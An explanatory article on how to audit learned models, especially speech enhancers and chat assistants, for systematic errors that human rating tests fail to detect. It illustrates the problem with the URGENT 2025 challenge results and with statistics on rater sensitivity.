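# Finding systematic errors in learned models that human raters do not detect

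## Learned predictors, rating tests and systematic error

A speech enhancer is a program that turns a noisy recording of a voice into a cleaner one. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which listeners gave the best average rating to an enhancer that sometimes changed the speaker's words. The listeners had no clean recording to compare with, and the invented words sounded natural.

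The enhancer is a learned predictor, which is a model fitted to data that outputs an estimate, a signal, an image, a text or a score. Chat assistants and programs that reconstruct medical images from incomplete scans are also learned predictors. Developers often judge them with a rating test, in which people score or compare outputs. This is sensible for a product that people will listen to, look at or read. But an error that raters do not notice does not change the score, and if it also has the same direction from one output to the next, it adds up instead of cancelling.

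### Error, bias and variance

Measuring an error requires a reference, which is the true or original signal, image or answer to compare the output with. For an enhancer, the reference is the clean recording before anyone added noise. An error metric is a number computed from the output and the reference, without asking a rater.

Two examples from speech show how different such metrics can be. Aalto University's *Objective quality evaluation* defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the energy of the clean signal divided by the energy of the difference between the clean and processed signals. The word error rate is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted relative to a reference text, divided by the number of words in that text. Aalto University's *Subjective quality evaluation* gives the example of "How to recognize speech" heard as "How to wreck a nice beach". The two sentences sound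 much alike, but two substitutions and two insertions against four reference words make an error rate of 100%.

For a predictor that outputs a number, the signed error is simply prediction minus truth:

e = ŷ − y

Take two invented models that estimate people's ages from photographs.

| Photograph | True age | Model A | Error of A | Model B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33 | +3 | 27 | −3 |
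| 2 | 40 | 41 | +1 | 42 | +2 |
| 3 | 50 | 54 | +4 | 48 | −2 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 63 | +3 |

The mean squared error, the average of e², is 26/4 = 6.5 for both models. By that metric they are equally good. Yet model A never guesses too low, while model B's errors cancel exactly. To separate the two cases, write b for the mean signed error and split each error into b and its deviation from b. Squaring and averaging gives

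mean of e² = b² + mean of (e − b)²

The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For model A, b is +2, so 6.5 = 4 + 2.5. For model B, b is 0 and the whole 6.5 is variance. Someone who used model A to estimate the average age of a large crowd would come out about two years too high, however many photographs went in. With model B the estimate would come out about right. (Machine-learning textbooks apply the same algebra to a different average, taken over many models trained on different samples of data. For an audit of one finished model, the average runs over inputs.)

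A systematic error, or bias, is an error that does not average out. It keeps its direction over all inputs or over an identifiable part of them, so whether an error counts as bias or scatter depends on how the auditor groups the inputs. Suppose photographs 1 and 3 show women and photographs 2 and 4 show men. Model B then underestimates women's ages by 2.5 years on average and overestimates men's by the same amount. Its overall bias is zero, but 6.25 of the 6.5 counted as variance comes from the difference between the two groups.

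Squaring an error discards its sign, so an auditor cannot use the mean squared error or the signal-to-noise ratio to determine whether a model's errors tend to be positive or negative. One paragraph of text cannot be subtracted from another, so to audit text, the auditor first has to choose a quantity that can be too high or too low, such as the length of the answer or the number of false statements in it.

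### What raters decide in a rating test

Rating tests differ in the question that raters answer and in whether they get the reference.

| Test | What the rater gets | What the rater reports | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute category rating (ACR) | One output | Quality, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) | No |
| Degradation category rating (DCR) | The reference, then the output | Degradation, from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (inaudible) | Yes, labelled |
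| Comparison category rating (CCR) | Two versions of one clip | How much better or worse one is, from −3 to +3 | In some tests, unlabelled |
| MUSHRA | The reference and several versions of one clip | Quality of each version, from 0 to 100 | Yes, once labelled and once hidden |
| ABX | Samples A and B, then X, a copy of one of them | Whether X is A or B | Only if the tester uses it as A or B |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Two samples | Which one has a named property, with no ties | Only if the tester uses it as one of the two |
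| Preference vote on chat assistants | Two answers to one prompt | The better answer, or a tie | Normally no |

Speech quality tests usually use absolute category rating, and the average of the ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunication standards, specifies the laboratory procedure in Recommendation P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996). Recommendation P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*, adapts the test for paid participants who listen at home on their own devices.

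*P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (Sach, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the many checks that a P.808 session uses to catch careless workers. Workers answer questions about their hearing and write down speech heard in noise, then show that their room is quiet enough and that they are using both earphones, and practise on clips that cover the whole range of quality. The clips they rate include some of known extreme quality and some in which a voice interrupts to tell the worker which answer to select. The organisers discard sessions that fail and collect at least eight valid ratings per clip.

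The procedure gives stable scores. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, compared crowd scores with laboratory scores for 50 kinds of telephone degradation and found a correlation of 0.95. When they repeated another test on five days with new raters each time, the average scores of the systems correlated at 0.99. But stable scores can still be inaccurate. Listeners in the 2025 competition were asked "How do you rate the overall quality of the following speech sample?", and Saijo and colleagues point out that a listener without the reference can hardly mark down a wrong word that sounds natural. Repeating the test with a second panel would not reveal such errors, because the new listeners would miss them too.

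A mean opinion score also has no fixed meaning, because listeners grade each clip partly against the others they have just heard. *A review on subjective and objective evaluation of synthetic speech* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1992 experiment in which the scores of four Swedish speech synthesisers fell when the experimenters added recordings of natural speech to the test. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) advises readers to ignore any comparison of scores from different listening tests.

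Comparison category rating makes the contrast between two clips explicit, but it creates more items to rate. Six enhancers produce 15 pairs per source recording, so the data for *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026) contain 12,600 pairs for comparison but only 5,040 single clips for absolute rating, both from the same 840 source recordings. The name also covers two different designs. In Naderi and Cutler's version, one of the two clips is the reference, though listeners do not know which. In the VoiceMOS data, both clips come from enhancers, so the result shows which one people like better but not whether either is faithful to what the speaker said.

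In MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", listeners rate processed audio against the original. Under ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), they switch freely between the labelled reference and up to twelve unlabelled signals. One of these is the reference again, and two are anchors, which are copies with the high frequencies cut off above 3.5 and 7 kilohertz. Testers discard listeners who score the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items. The rating covers every difference listeners detect between the reference and the processed version, so a changed word should lower the score even if it is beautifully spoken. The test requires the original, and no clean version exists for a real recording made in a noisy street.

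ABX and forced-choice tests measure only whether people can tell two samples apart or which of two has more of some property. Guessing gets half the answers right on average, and a listener who guesses will get at least 12 of 16 ABX trials right about 4% of the time. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, used the related triangle test, in which listeners pick the odd one out of three clips and guessing succeeds a third of the time. Their 92 listeners were right in 70% of trials. Assuming they guessed at random when they heard no difference, they heard one in about 55% of trials. In a separate test, the same listeners chose the clip they would prefer for everyday listening. They could tell every enhancer's output from the clean reference, but on average they liked one enhancer exactly as much as the reference, so a preference test alone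 would not have revealed that audible difference.

The usual test for chat assistants is the pairwise vote, in which a person writes a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks one. Analysts commonly turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each assistant a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))). A gap of 0.4 in strength means that A wins about 60% of votes. The strengths summarise what voters liked, and a voter who asks about an unfamiliar subject has nothing to check the answers against and may prefer a wrong answer because it is fluently written. Developers can also use these votes for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to predict the output people will prefer and then train the assistant to score well on it.

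### Forms of hidden bias

A hidden bias is a systematic error that raters do not detect in the rating test being used. Whether an error is hidden therefore depends on the test, since raters may miss it in an absolute rating test but notice it easily in MUSHRA.

Some hidden biases are small constant shifts, like the two years that model A adds. An image reconstructor might make every picture slightly too bright, and a rater without a reference would see a normal picture. Even with a reference, the difference may be too small to perceive, and adding raters will not help if none of them can perceive it. Testers sometimes remove the shift before raters judge the outputs. Jepsen and Jensen played all outputs at equal loudness, which is good practice because loudness sways judgements, but an enhancer that made every voice too quiet would have passed their test. The ITU reserves MUSHRA for medium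 and large impairments and has a separate method for small ones. It also accepts a finding of "no difference" only if the experimenters show that their test was sensitive enough to detect one.

An error can also be large but confined to a subgroup or to rare inputs, so that it barely changes the average score. If 2% of the clips in a test come from speakers with a particular accent, and listeners rate those clips one point lower, the overall mean drops by 0.02. Sach and colleagues report confidence intervals of about ±0.06 around the mean scores of whole systems, so a drop of that size is too small to detect reliably. The group may also be missing from the test. The organisers of the 2025 competition had time to collect ratings for English only. In Chinese, a speech recogniser could recognise only 20% of characters in the output of the system that listeners rated highest, compared with 69%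 in the untreated noisy recordings.

Learned models can also hallucinate, producing plausible but false details that the input does not support. *PASE* (2025), a paper on speech enhancers, separates linguistic hallucination, which changes what the speaker said, from acoustic hallucination, which changes who seems to be speaking. Even an error as large as a wrong word or name can go unnoticed because it doesn't sound or look like a defect. The raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accept as right, is a useful measure of this problem.

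Invented words are a bias only when they tend in the same direction. There is reason to expect that they will, since a model has to fill gaps with whatever was common in its training data. Saijo and colleagues tested the enhancer that listeners had liked best on Japanese speech in heavy noise. It had never been trained on Japanese, and its output sometimes resembled English or another European language.

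### What an audit must deliver

An audit has to establish that a bias exists, how large it is and on which inputs it occurs.

Detecting a systematic error requires evidence about the truth, and a difference between two outputs is not enough. For example, a triangle test can show that two enhancers sound different, but not which one altered the speech. Where no reference exists, the auditor has to obtain trusted labels, which are judgements treated as correct because they come from a known answer, a full test, or careful experts with no time limit. Researchers can check whether an audit method works by trying it on a planted bias, which is one deliberately put into a model.

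An audit should report the size of a systematic error in the units of the model's output, such as years of age or wrong words per hundred, rather than in points on a rating scale, which measure how much raters minded the error. The size also determines how much evidence the audit needs. If a model's age estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 years, then n labelled photographs give an estimate of the bias with a standard error of 1.6/√n years. A dozen photographs are enough to detect a bias of two years, but detecting a bias of a tenth of a year takes about a thousand.

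The right correction for a bias depends on which groups it affects. If every output is shifted by the same amount, a developer can subtract that amount from each one. A single correction would not help model B, because its errors for women and men run in opposite directions. Searching for the affected group can also produce false alarms. An auditor who tests a hundred groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms even if the model has no bias, and so needs fresh data to confirm any bias the search finds.

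## Why raters miss systematic errors

Enough ratings will expose an error that makes each output seem only slightly worse. But more ratings won't help if raters lack the information to notice the error or are answering a different question.

### Errors near the limit of perception

In signal detection theory, the standard account of how people notice faint signals, a rater who inspects an output forms an impression of how faulty it is, and that impression varies at random from one inspection to the next. The theory does not assume a fixed threshold below which the rater notices nothing. Faulty outputs give a stronger impression on average than sound ones. The rater's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the random variation.

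Raters also differ in how strong an impression they need before they complain. To separate this criterion from sensitivity, researchers count hits (faulty outputs that the rater flags) and false alarms (sound outputs that the rater flags). The usual estimate, which *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* sets out, is

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

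where Z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Here are two invented raters with the same sensitivity:

| Rater | Sound outputs flagged | Faulty outputs flagged | Faulty outputs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to complain | 30% | 41% | 59% | 0.3 |
| Slow to complain | 5% | 9% | 91% | 0.3 |

The raters' false positive rate is the share of faulty outputs they accept (signal detection theory calls this the miss rate). It differs greatly between these two people, although both perceive the fault equally well. Counting correct answers would also mislead, because when half the outputs are faulty, the person who is quick to complain is right 56% of the time and the person who is slow to complain is right 52% of the time. *Visual processing*, a study of visual perception, makes the same point about observers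 who are unwilling to guess.

A two-alternative forced choice largely avoids this problem. The rater gets one sound and one faulty output and has to pick the faulty one, so a general reluctance to complain no longer matters. The rater is right whenever the faulty output happens to give the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and, because independent variances add, a standard deviation of √2. Therefore

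proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d′ = 0.3 this gives Φ(0.212), or 58.4%, against 50% for pure guessing.

### Too few trials

An experimenter who wants to show that raters can detect an error has to collect more correct answers than guessing would plausibly produce. The power of the test is the probability that it succeeds when the raters really do have some sensitivity. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the approximate number of trials is

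n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the true proportion correct. With p = 0.584, n is about 217.

| d′ | Proportion correct | Trials for 80% power | Power with 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | about 1,940 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 58.4% | about 217 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | about 79 | 21% |

With 20 trials, raters need 15 correct answers to pass the test, because guessing yields 14 or more almost 6% of the time. At d′ = 0.3, they will reach 15 only about one time in ten. An informal test in which a few colleagues compare a few clips will therefore usually miss the error, even if it is in every clip. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that all raters are equally sensitive. Ten people doing 22 trials each tell us less about raters in general than 217 people doing one trial each.

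These figures are for a test designed to detect one known difference. Ratings on a scale are usually less sensitive. *Analysing Shortcomings of Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (Henter, King and colleagues, 2018) reviews how to compare speech synthesisers. It ranks preference and discrimination tests first for detecting differences, and reports that MUSHRA detects more differences than the mean opinion score.

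Researchers rarely work out how many judgements they need. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three raters and 170 samples. That can be plenty for comparing the general quality of two systems. But if an error affects 2% of outputs, it will appear in about three or four of 170 samples, and the raters would have to notice most of them and treat them as a pattern.

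### No significant difference

An experimenter who runs too few trials might report that people cannot hear an error when they can hear it quite well. Suppose that raters pick the faulty output in 11 of 20 trials. The result is not significantly different from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval for the proportion correct runs from about 32% to 77%, and 77% corresponds to a d′ of about 1, which would mean that raters hear the error quite well.

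An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The experimenter first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. If the margin is 55% correct in a forced choice and raters are guessing, the study needs about 615 trials for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. A small, noisy study can easily find "no significant difference", but it will almost always fail an equivalence test.

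An experimenter comparing average ratings might accept differences of up to 0.1 points in either direction. They can then declare two systems equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1. Sach and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±0.06 for single systems. If the two means are independent, the 90% interval for their difference is about ±0.07, so the observed difference would have to be below 0.03 points to declare the systems equivalent.

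Even a successful equivalence test shows only that raters react similarly to two outputs. A model that guesses everyone's age two years too high might pass, because two years is hard to see in a face. An audit therefore has to base its equivalence margin on how the output will be used.

### Distortions of the rating scale

A larger panel reduces random scatter, but it does not remove biases that affect the whole panel. In *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests*, a review published by the Audio Engineering Society, Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech (2008) put the errors in such tests at up to 40% of the scale's range, or 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, the best and worst of 13 enhancers listed by Sach and colleagues differ by 0.61 points. The causes of these errors include personal preferences, the appearance of the equipment, and listeners' expectations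 or mood. The look of the rating screen can also make scores bunch at a few values.

The 40% is an upper limit, and an influence that shifts all systems equally does not distort comparisons between them. Zielinski and colleagues therefore advise treating the results as relative. But even relative results depend on what else is in the test, because listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale whatever the samples are like (range-equalising bias).

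Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how a recording's ratings depend on the other recordings in the test. They used recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers and voice converters, that listeners had already rated in one large test. They repeated the test with the better half of the sources, then the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11, five of which were natural human speech. One synthesiser's score fell by 1.28 points when it was tested with only the other ten. None of the top 11 had received a rating of 1 in the original test, but many such ratings appeared after the worse sources were removed.

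Narrowing the range also revealed differences that the large test had hidden. Among the same 11 sources, the number of pairs with a statistically significant difference rose from 2 to 25. Each source had 304 ratings in the large test and 384 in the small one, so extra data can explain only a little of the increase. The small test also needs a less strict correction for multiple comparisons, which may explain some more. Including several poor systems in a listening test may therefore hide a fault in one of the good ones.

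Anchors, the deliberately degraded copies in a MUSHRA test, do not fully solve this. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of good and bad samples even though the anchors stayed the same. Listeners also avoid the ends of the scale. In *ODAQ* (2024), a public collection of MUSHRA ratings, the lowest average for any item was 10.6 out of 100, and most of the scores above 95 went to the hidden reference. This makes it harder to tell a very bad output from a terrible one, or a nearly perfect output from a perfect one.

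Inattention adds noise to ratings. When Sach and colleagues ran their test in four languages, 82% of the English submissions passed the reliability checks at the first attempt, compared with 41% of the Chinese and 29% of the Japanese. But attentive raters who have no way of knowing that a word is wrong will also pass these checks.

### No reference, and a question about quality

A listener who doesn't have the clean recording can't tell a well-formed wrong word from a well-formed right one. In signal detection terms, d′, the measure of how well the listener can distinguish the two, is zero, so more trials would not help detect the error.

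In the 2025 competition, a speech recogniser could barely transcribe the Chinese output of the enhancer with the best English rating. Listeners still gave that output 3.33 points, compared with 1.84 for the untreated noisy recordings. Sach and colleagues also compared the sequence of speech sounds in each output with the sequence in the clean recording, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The enhancer's Chinese output scored 0.56, no closer to the clean recordings than the untreated recordings, which scored 0.59. The listeners may be part of the explanation, because the organisers asked for fluency in the language but could not ensure that workers were native speakers. The organisers recommend native listeners for such tests.

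Asking raters about quality directs their attention to it. Saijo and colleagues, who ran the competition, concluded that generative enhancers need a new kind of listening test that accounts for the spoken words and the speaker's identity. *AuraSE* (2026), a paper on an enhancer built to hallucinate less, describes one attempt at such a test. Fifteen experienced listeners compared enhanced clips with the noisy originals. Their instructions listed changes in meaning or speaker as errors. They rated 200 clips from five systems, and each clip got at least five ratings.

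This gives the listeners both a partial reference and a reason to use it, but two weaknesses remain. First, they gave a single score for six qualities, including clarity, leftover noise and fidelity to the content, so a very clean voice could make up for a wrong word. Second, the noisy original is least useful where hallucination is most likely. According to *Are These Even Words?* (2025), speech models tend to produce meaningless speech-like sounds when the input is severely degraded or ambiguous. Listeners may not be able to make out the original words in those passages either.

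Raters of text face similar difficulties. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer checks the eligibility rules and marks the answer correct, while another thinks of the citizen who will miss the deadline and marks it wrong. Omissions are especially easy to overlook without a reference, because every sentence the reviewer reads may be true.

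### Too little time to check

Reading an answer takes much less time than checking it. Suppose an answer contains 20 factual statements, one of them false, and a rater has time to look up four. If the rater chooses the four at random, they have a 20% chance of finding the false one. Three raters who choose independently have a 49% chance between them. If all three check the same four statements, perhaps the most surprising ones, the chance falls back to 20%. A model that is usually wrong about dull details could pass many such reviews undetected.

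An experiment by the economist Emma Wiles and researchers from the Boston Consulting Group's research institute gives an idea of how much people miss under time pressure. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a draft paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), describes how they gave managers in finance and human resources five documents with built-in errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The final sample was 813 people, most of them senior. The researchers recruited them in the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

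The researchers scored each manager with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that were real errors with the share of real errors that the manager flagged. The average was 0.48 among managers who believed they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Unlike most raters of chat assistants, these managers were professionals looking for mistakes in familiar kinds of document. Everyone had 20 minutes, so the experiment did not measure how much better they would have done with more time.

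The study's real purpose was to test the effect of a label. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, others that the author was an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that it was a human employee called Alex. Across the whole sample, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers found an effect only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. In that group, the "AI employee" label lowered F1 by 0.069, or about 16%, from an average of 0.44 with the "AI tool" label. These managers also assigned themselves less of the responsibility and asked for a further review more often.

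The result for this group is suggestive but needs repeating. About 23% of managers in the initial survey came from such organisations. If the share was similar in the final sample, the group had fewer than 200 members, split across three labels. The researchers also did not assign managers to organisations at random, although they checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI and found that none explained the pattern. The experiment does not support the broader claim that calling an AI system an employee generally makes people careless.

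### Fluent output

People often judge a text's accuracy partly by how it is written. This often works for human authors, because someone who writes precisely and cites sources has usually taken some care with the facts. A language model can write precisely and cite sources even when its facts are wrong, so a rater who relies on these signs will accept well-written errors.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how this happens in practice. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, and two analysts then examined their judgements. The first round had ten questions about real events, the second had seven about everyday problems such as the rights of bus passengers, and the third had six designed to mislead, several of them about things that did not exist. When asked about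 an invented "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels, Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes, and cited credible references about related subjects. The references were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the error.

The evaluators often mixed up criteria that the form kept separate, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. In the first round, some of their written explanations contradicted their scores. If a rater's impression of one quality influences their scores for the others, a separate "correctness" question may just measure fluency again.

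The study is weak evidence about raters in general. All the participants were academic researchers from one team, and three evaluators are too few to give a reliable rate of missed errors. The researchers also changed the questions and the rating form between rounds, so the drift towards surface cues could have come from either change or from fatigue. The study is more useful as a detailed description of how a careful reader comes to accept a wrong answer. Raters' preference for long, well-formatted answers also makes them more likely to accept wrong ones, and training a model on their ratings can make its errors harder for them to spot.

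### Agreement between raters

Agreement among raters does not show that they are right. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which means that another panel, or the same panel on another day, would give similar scores, from validity, which means that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. As Tallam points out, five people with the same misunderstanding will agree with one another and still be wrong.

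A simple model shows why adding raters improves only reliability. Write the score that rater i gives to output j as

score = tⱼ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where t is the score the output deserves, s is an error that all raters share, and e is the individual rater's own deviation. Averaging over n raters divides the variance of e by n and leaves s untouched. Suppose that s has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across outputs and e one of 1 point. The typical error of the average score is then 0.46 points with 8 raters and 0.32 with 100, and it can never fall below 0.3. Meanwhile the scores of two large panels will correlate almost perfectly, because both contain the same s. The stable scores that Naderi and Cutler found are therefore no evidence that listeners notice wrong words.

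Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Mei and colleagues computed it for the people who coded their 284 papers. On yes-or-no questions, the coders agreed with the lead researchers 81% of the time, for a kappa of 0.51, which implies that they would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for accidental agreement but not for agreement that comes from a shared mistake, because it is calculated from the raters' answers without checking whether they are correct.

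Only 46% of the 284 papers reported any measure of agreement. An earlier survey in *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on summaries of long texts, or 27%, reported one, so reporting may be becoming more common, though the two surveys covered different kinds of work. Mei and colleagues do not treat a measure of agreement as sufficient evidence of a good evaluation. Low agreement can come from unclear instructions or from honest differences of opinion, and only about half of the papers they read described the instructions given to raters.

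Raters can also share a mistake with the model. Oliveira and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that language models learn common misconceptions from human writing. A rater who holds the same misconception will mark an answer that repeats it as right. The model can also influence raters directly. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowd workers labelled texts with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. The same model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels.

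The way researchers resolve disagreement between raters can also hide errors. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explain their method, which is most often a majority vote. If only one of three raters spots a false statement, a majority vote discards the correct judgement.

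## Comparing ratings with error metrics on the same outputs

An auditor who has the clean recordings, or transcripts of what the speakers said, can compute an error metric for every output and compare it with the raters' scores. Where the two disagree sharply, either the raters or the metric missed something. The auditor can usually find out which by listening to the output and comparing it with its reference.

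Both scores have to come from the same outputs, because some clips are much harder to enhance than others. The auditor also scores the unprocessed inputs. An enhancer that leaves more wrong words than it found has done damage, even if other enhancers did worse. Several kinds of metric are necessary, because each kind has its own weakness:

| Kind of metric | What it requires | Examples | Main weakness |
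|---|---|---|---|
| Signal comparison | The clean recording | PESQ, POLQA, ESTOI, signal-to-distortion ratio | Low scores for differences that people cannot hear |
| Reference-free quality | Only the output | DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS, SCOREQ | High scores for wrong words in a natural voice |
| Content | A transcript or the clean recording | Character accuracy, phone similarity | Results depend on the speech recogniser |
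| Speaker similarity | A recording of the speaker | Distance between numerical voice profiles | No information about the words |

An intrusive metric is one that requires a reference. *Are These Even Words?* divides intrusive metrics into those that compare how two recordings sound and those that compare what is said in them. Reference-free metrics for speech are mostly neural networks trained to predict mean opinion scores from earlier listening tests.

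The auditor ranks the systems by each score, separately for each language, speaker group and noise level. A system that ranks high on rater scores but low on content is worth examining, starting with the clips where those two scores differ most. The same procedure works for other outputs, such as reconstructed medical scans, where the metric might be the average error per pixel.

### Signed errors and limits of agreement

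Sometimes the output and the reference can be measured in the same units, such as decibels of loudness. The auditor can then subtract one from the other and use Bland–Altman analysis, which Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised in medical statistics as a way to compare two methods of measurement. It reports the mean signed difference, which is the bias, and the limits of agreement:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

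If the differences follow a normal curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits.

Suppose an enhancer changes the level of 100 clips by −0.2 dB on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 dB, and listeners notice only changes greater than 1 dB. The limits of agreement are −0.98 and +0.58 dB. Only two or three clips in a hundred should be off by more than 1 dB, so a listening test would almost certainly find nothing. But the standard error of the mean is 0.4/√100 = 0.04 dB, so the mean is five standard errors from zero. The enhancer clearly makes speech quieter on average, by between 0.12 and 0.28 dB.

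A bias of that size is harmless in a single clip. But a recording that passes through the same enhancer ten times ends up about 2 dB too quiet if each pass has the same average effect.

With 100 clips, each limit is uncertain by about 0.13 dB in either direction, so these data do not prove that 95% of clips stay within the 1 dB threshold.

The analysis normally includes a plot of each difference against the average of the two measurements. An enhancer that makes quiet clips louder and loud clips quieter might have a mean difference of zero, but the points on the plot would slope downwards. If the reference is exact, the auditor can put it on the horizontal axis instead. A noisy reference there creates a false slope, because a reference value that is too high by chance makes the difference too low.

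Correlation is a poor substitute for this analysis. If an enhancer made every clip exactly 0.2 dB too quiet, its output levels would still correlate perfectly with the reference levels.

### The URGENT 2025 challenge

In 2025, Saijo and colleagues organised a competition in the URGENT series, and its published results allow a full comparison of ratings and metrics. Each team had to build a single enhancer to handle seven kinds of damage, including background noise, echo, wind and missing stretches of sound. The final test had 900 clips, 150 in each of six languages. Half were clean recordings that the organisers had damaged, and half were real recordings. The main track had 22 entries, including the organisers' baseline and the untouched noisy recordings.

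Listeners liked entry T13 best of the enhancers. It is a purely generative model, which synthesises a new voice signal rather than just filtering the old one. The overall winner, T1, is a discriminative model, which learns to predict the clean signal directly.

| Score | Noisy input | T1 | T13 | Rank of T13 among 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion score (English only) | 2.13 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 1 |
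| DNSMOS | 1.90 | 2.88 | 3.10 | 1 |
| NISQA | 1.58 | 3.22 | 3.74 | 1 |
| UTMOS | 1.55 | 2.09 | 2.53 | 1 |
| PESQ | 1.31 | 2.64 | 1.34 | 21 |
| ESTOI | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 22 |
| Phone similarity | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 18 |
| Speaker similarity | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 22 |
| Character accuracy | 73.4% | 79.8% | 67.9% | 21 |

T13 ranked first in listener ratings and on all three reference-free metrics. But a speech recogniser got fewer characters right from T13's output than from the noisy input, and the voice in T13's output resembled the original speaker's less than the voice in the noisy input did.

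The low PESQ and ESTOI scores are weaker evidence of a fault, because a newly synthesised voice can differ from the original in timing and fine detail without changing any words. The main evidence against T13 is its scores for character accuracy and speaker similarity.

Combining the scores hides the pattern. The organisers averaged each entry's ranks within five categories of score and then averaged the five results. T13 came first in two categories and close to last in the other three, with ranks of 1, 21.7, 17.5, 21.5 and 1. These average 12.5, which put it in thirteenth place, so a reader of the final table would take it for a mediocre enhancer.

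The ratings cover only English, where T13's character accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 70.3% for the noisy input. This drop of 2.3 percentage points over 150 clips is too small to show that listeners overlooked a large loss of content. The comparison with T1 is stronger evidence that ratings and accuracy can disagree, because T1 reached 79.2% on the same clips, yet listeners rated it 0.45 points below T13.

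### Results in other languages

Sach and colleagues later also ran the listening test in German, Chinese and Japanese. The table shows their ratings beside the character accuracies and DNSMOS scores that Saijo and colleagues reported.

| Language | Character accuracy, noisy input | Character accuracy, T13 | DNSMOS, T13 | Mean opinion score, noisy input | Mean opinion score, T13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
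| English | 70.3% | 68.0% | 3.17 | 2.13 | 3.69 |
| German | 76.8% | 74.0% | 3.10 | 1.92 | 3.23 |
| French | 67.3% | 68.6% | 3.14 | – | – |
| Spanish | 80.8% | 80.9% | 2.97 | – | – |
| Chinese | 69.3% | 20.1% | 3.16 | 1.84 | 3.33 |
| Japanese | 74.5% | 36.8% | 3.07 | 1.73 | 3.11 |

The collapse in Chinese character accuracy hardly affected the ratings. T13's output was rated 1.49 points above the noisy input in Chinese, compared with 1.56 in English. Its Chinese rating was the second highest among the 13 enhancers that Sach and colleagues list. DNSMOS did not detect the failure either. It gave the Chinese output a higher score than the Spanish output, in which the recogniser found no loss.

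T13 lost its first place. It averaged 3.34 over the four languages, behind another entry at 3.39, although their confidence intervals overlap. Some listeners may have noticed the wrong words, or the output may just have sounded less natural in languages with less training data.

Even the overall character accuracy understates the problem. The plain average of T13's six figures is 58.1%, well below the published 67.9%. The organisers probably pooled all characters before dividing, which would give Chinese and Japanese less weight because their sentences contain fewer characters. An auditor should therefore break down both the ratings and the content metrics by group.

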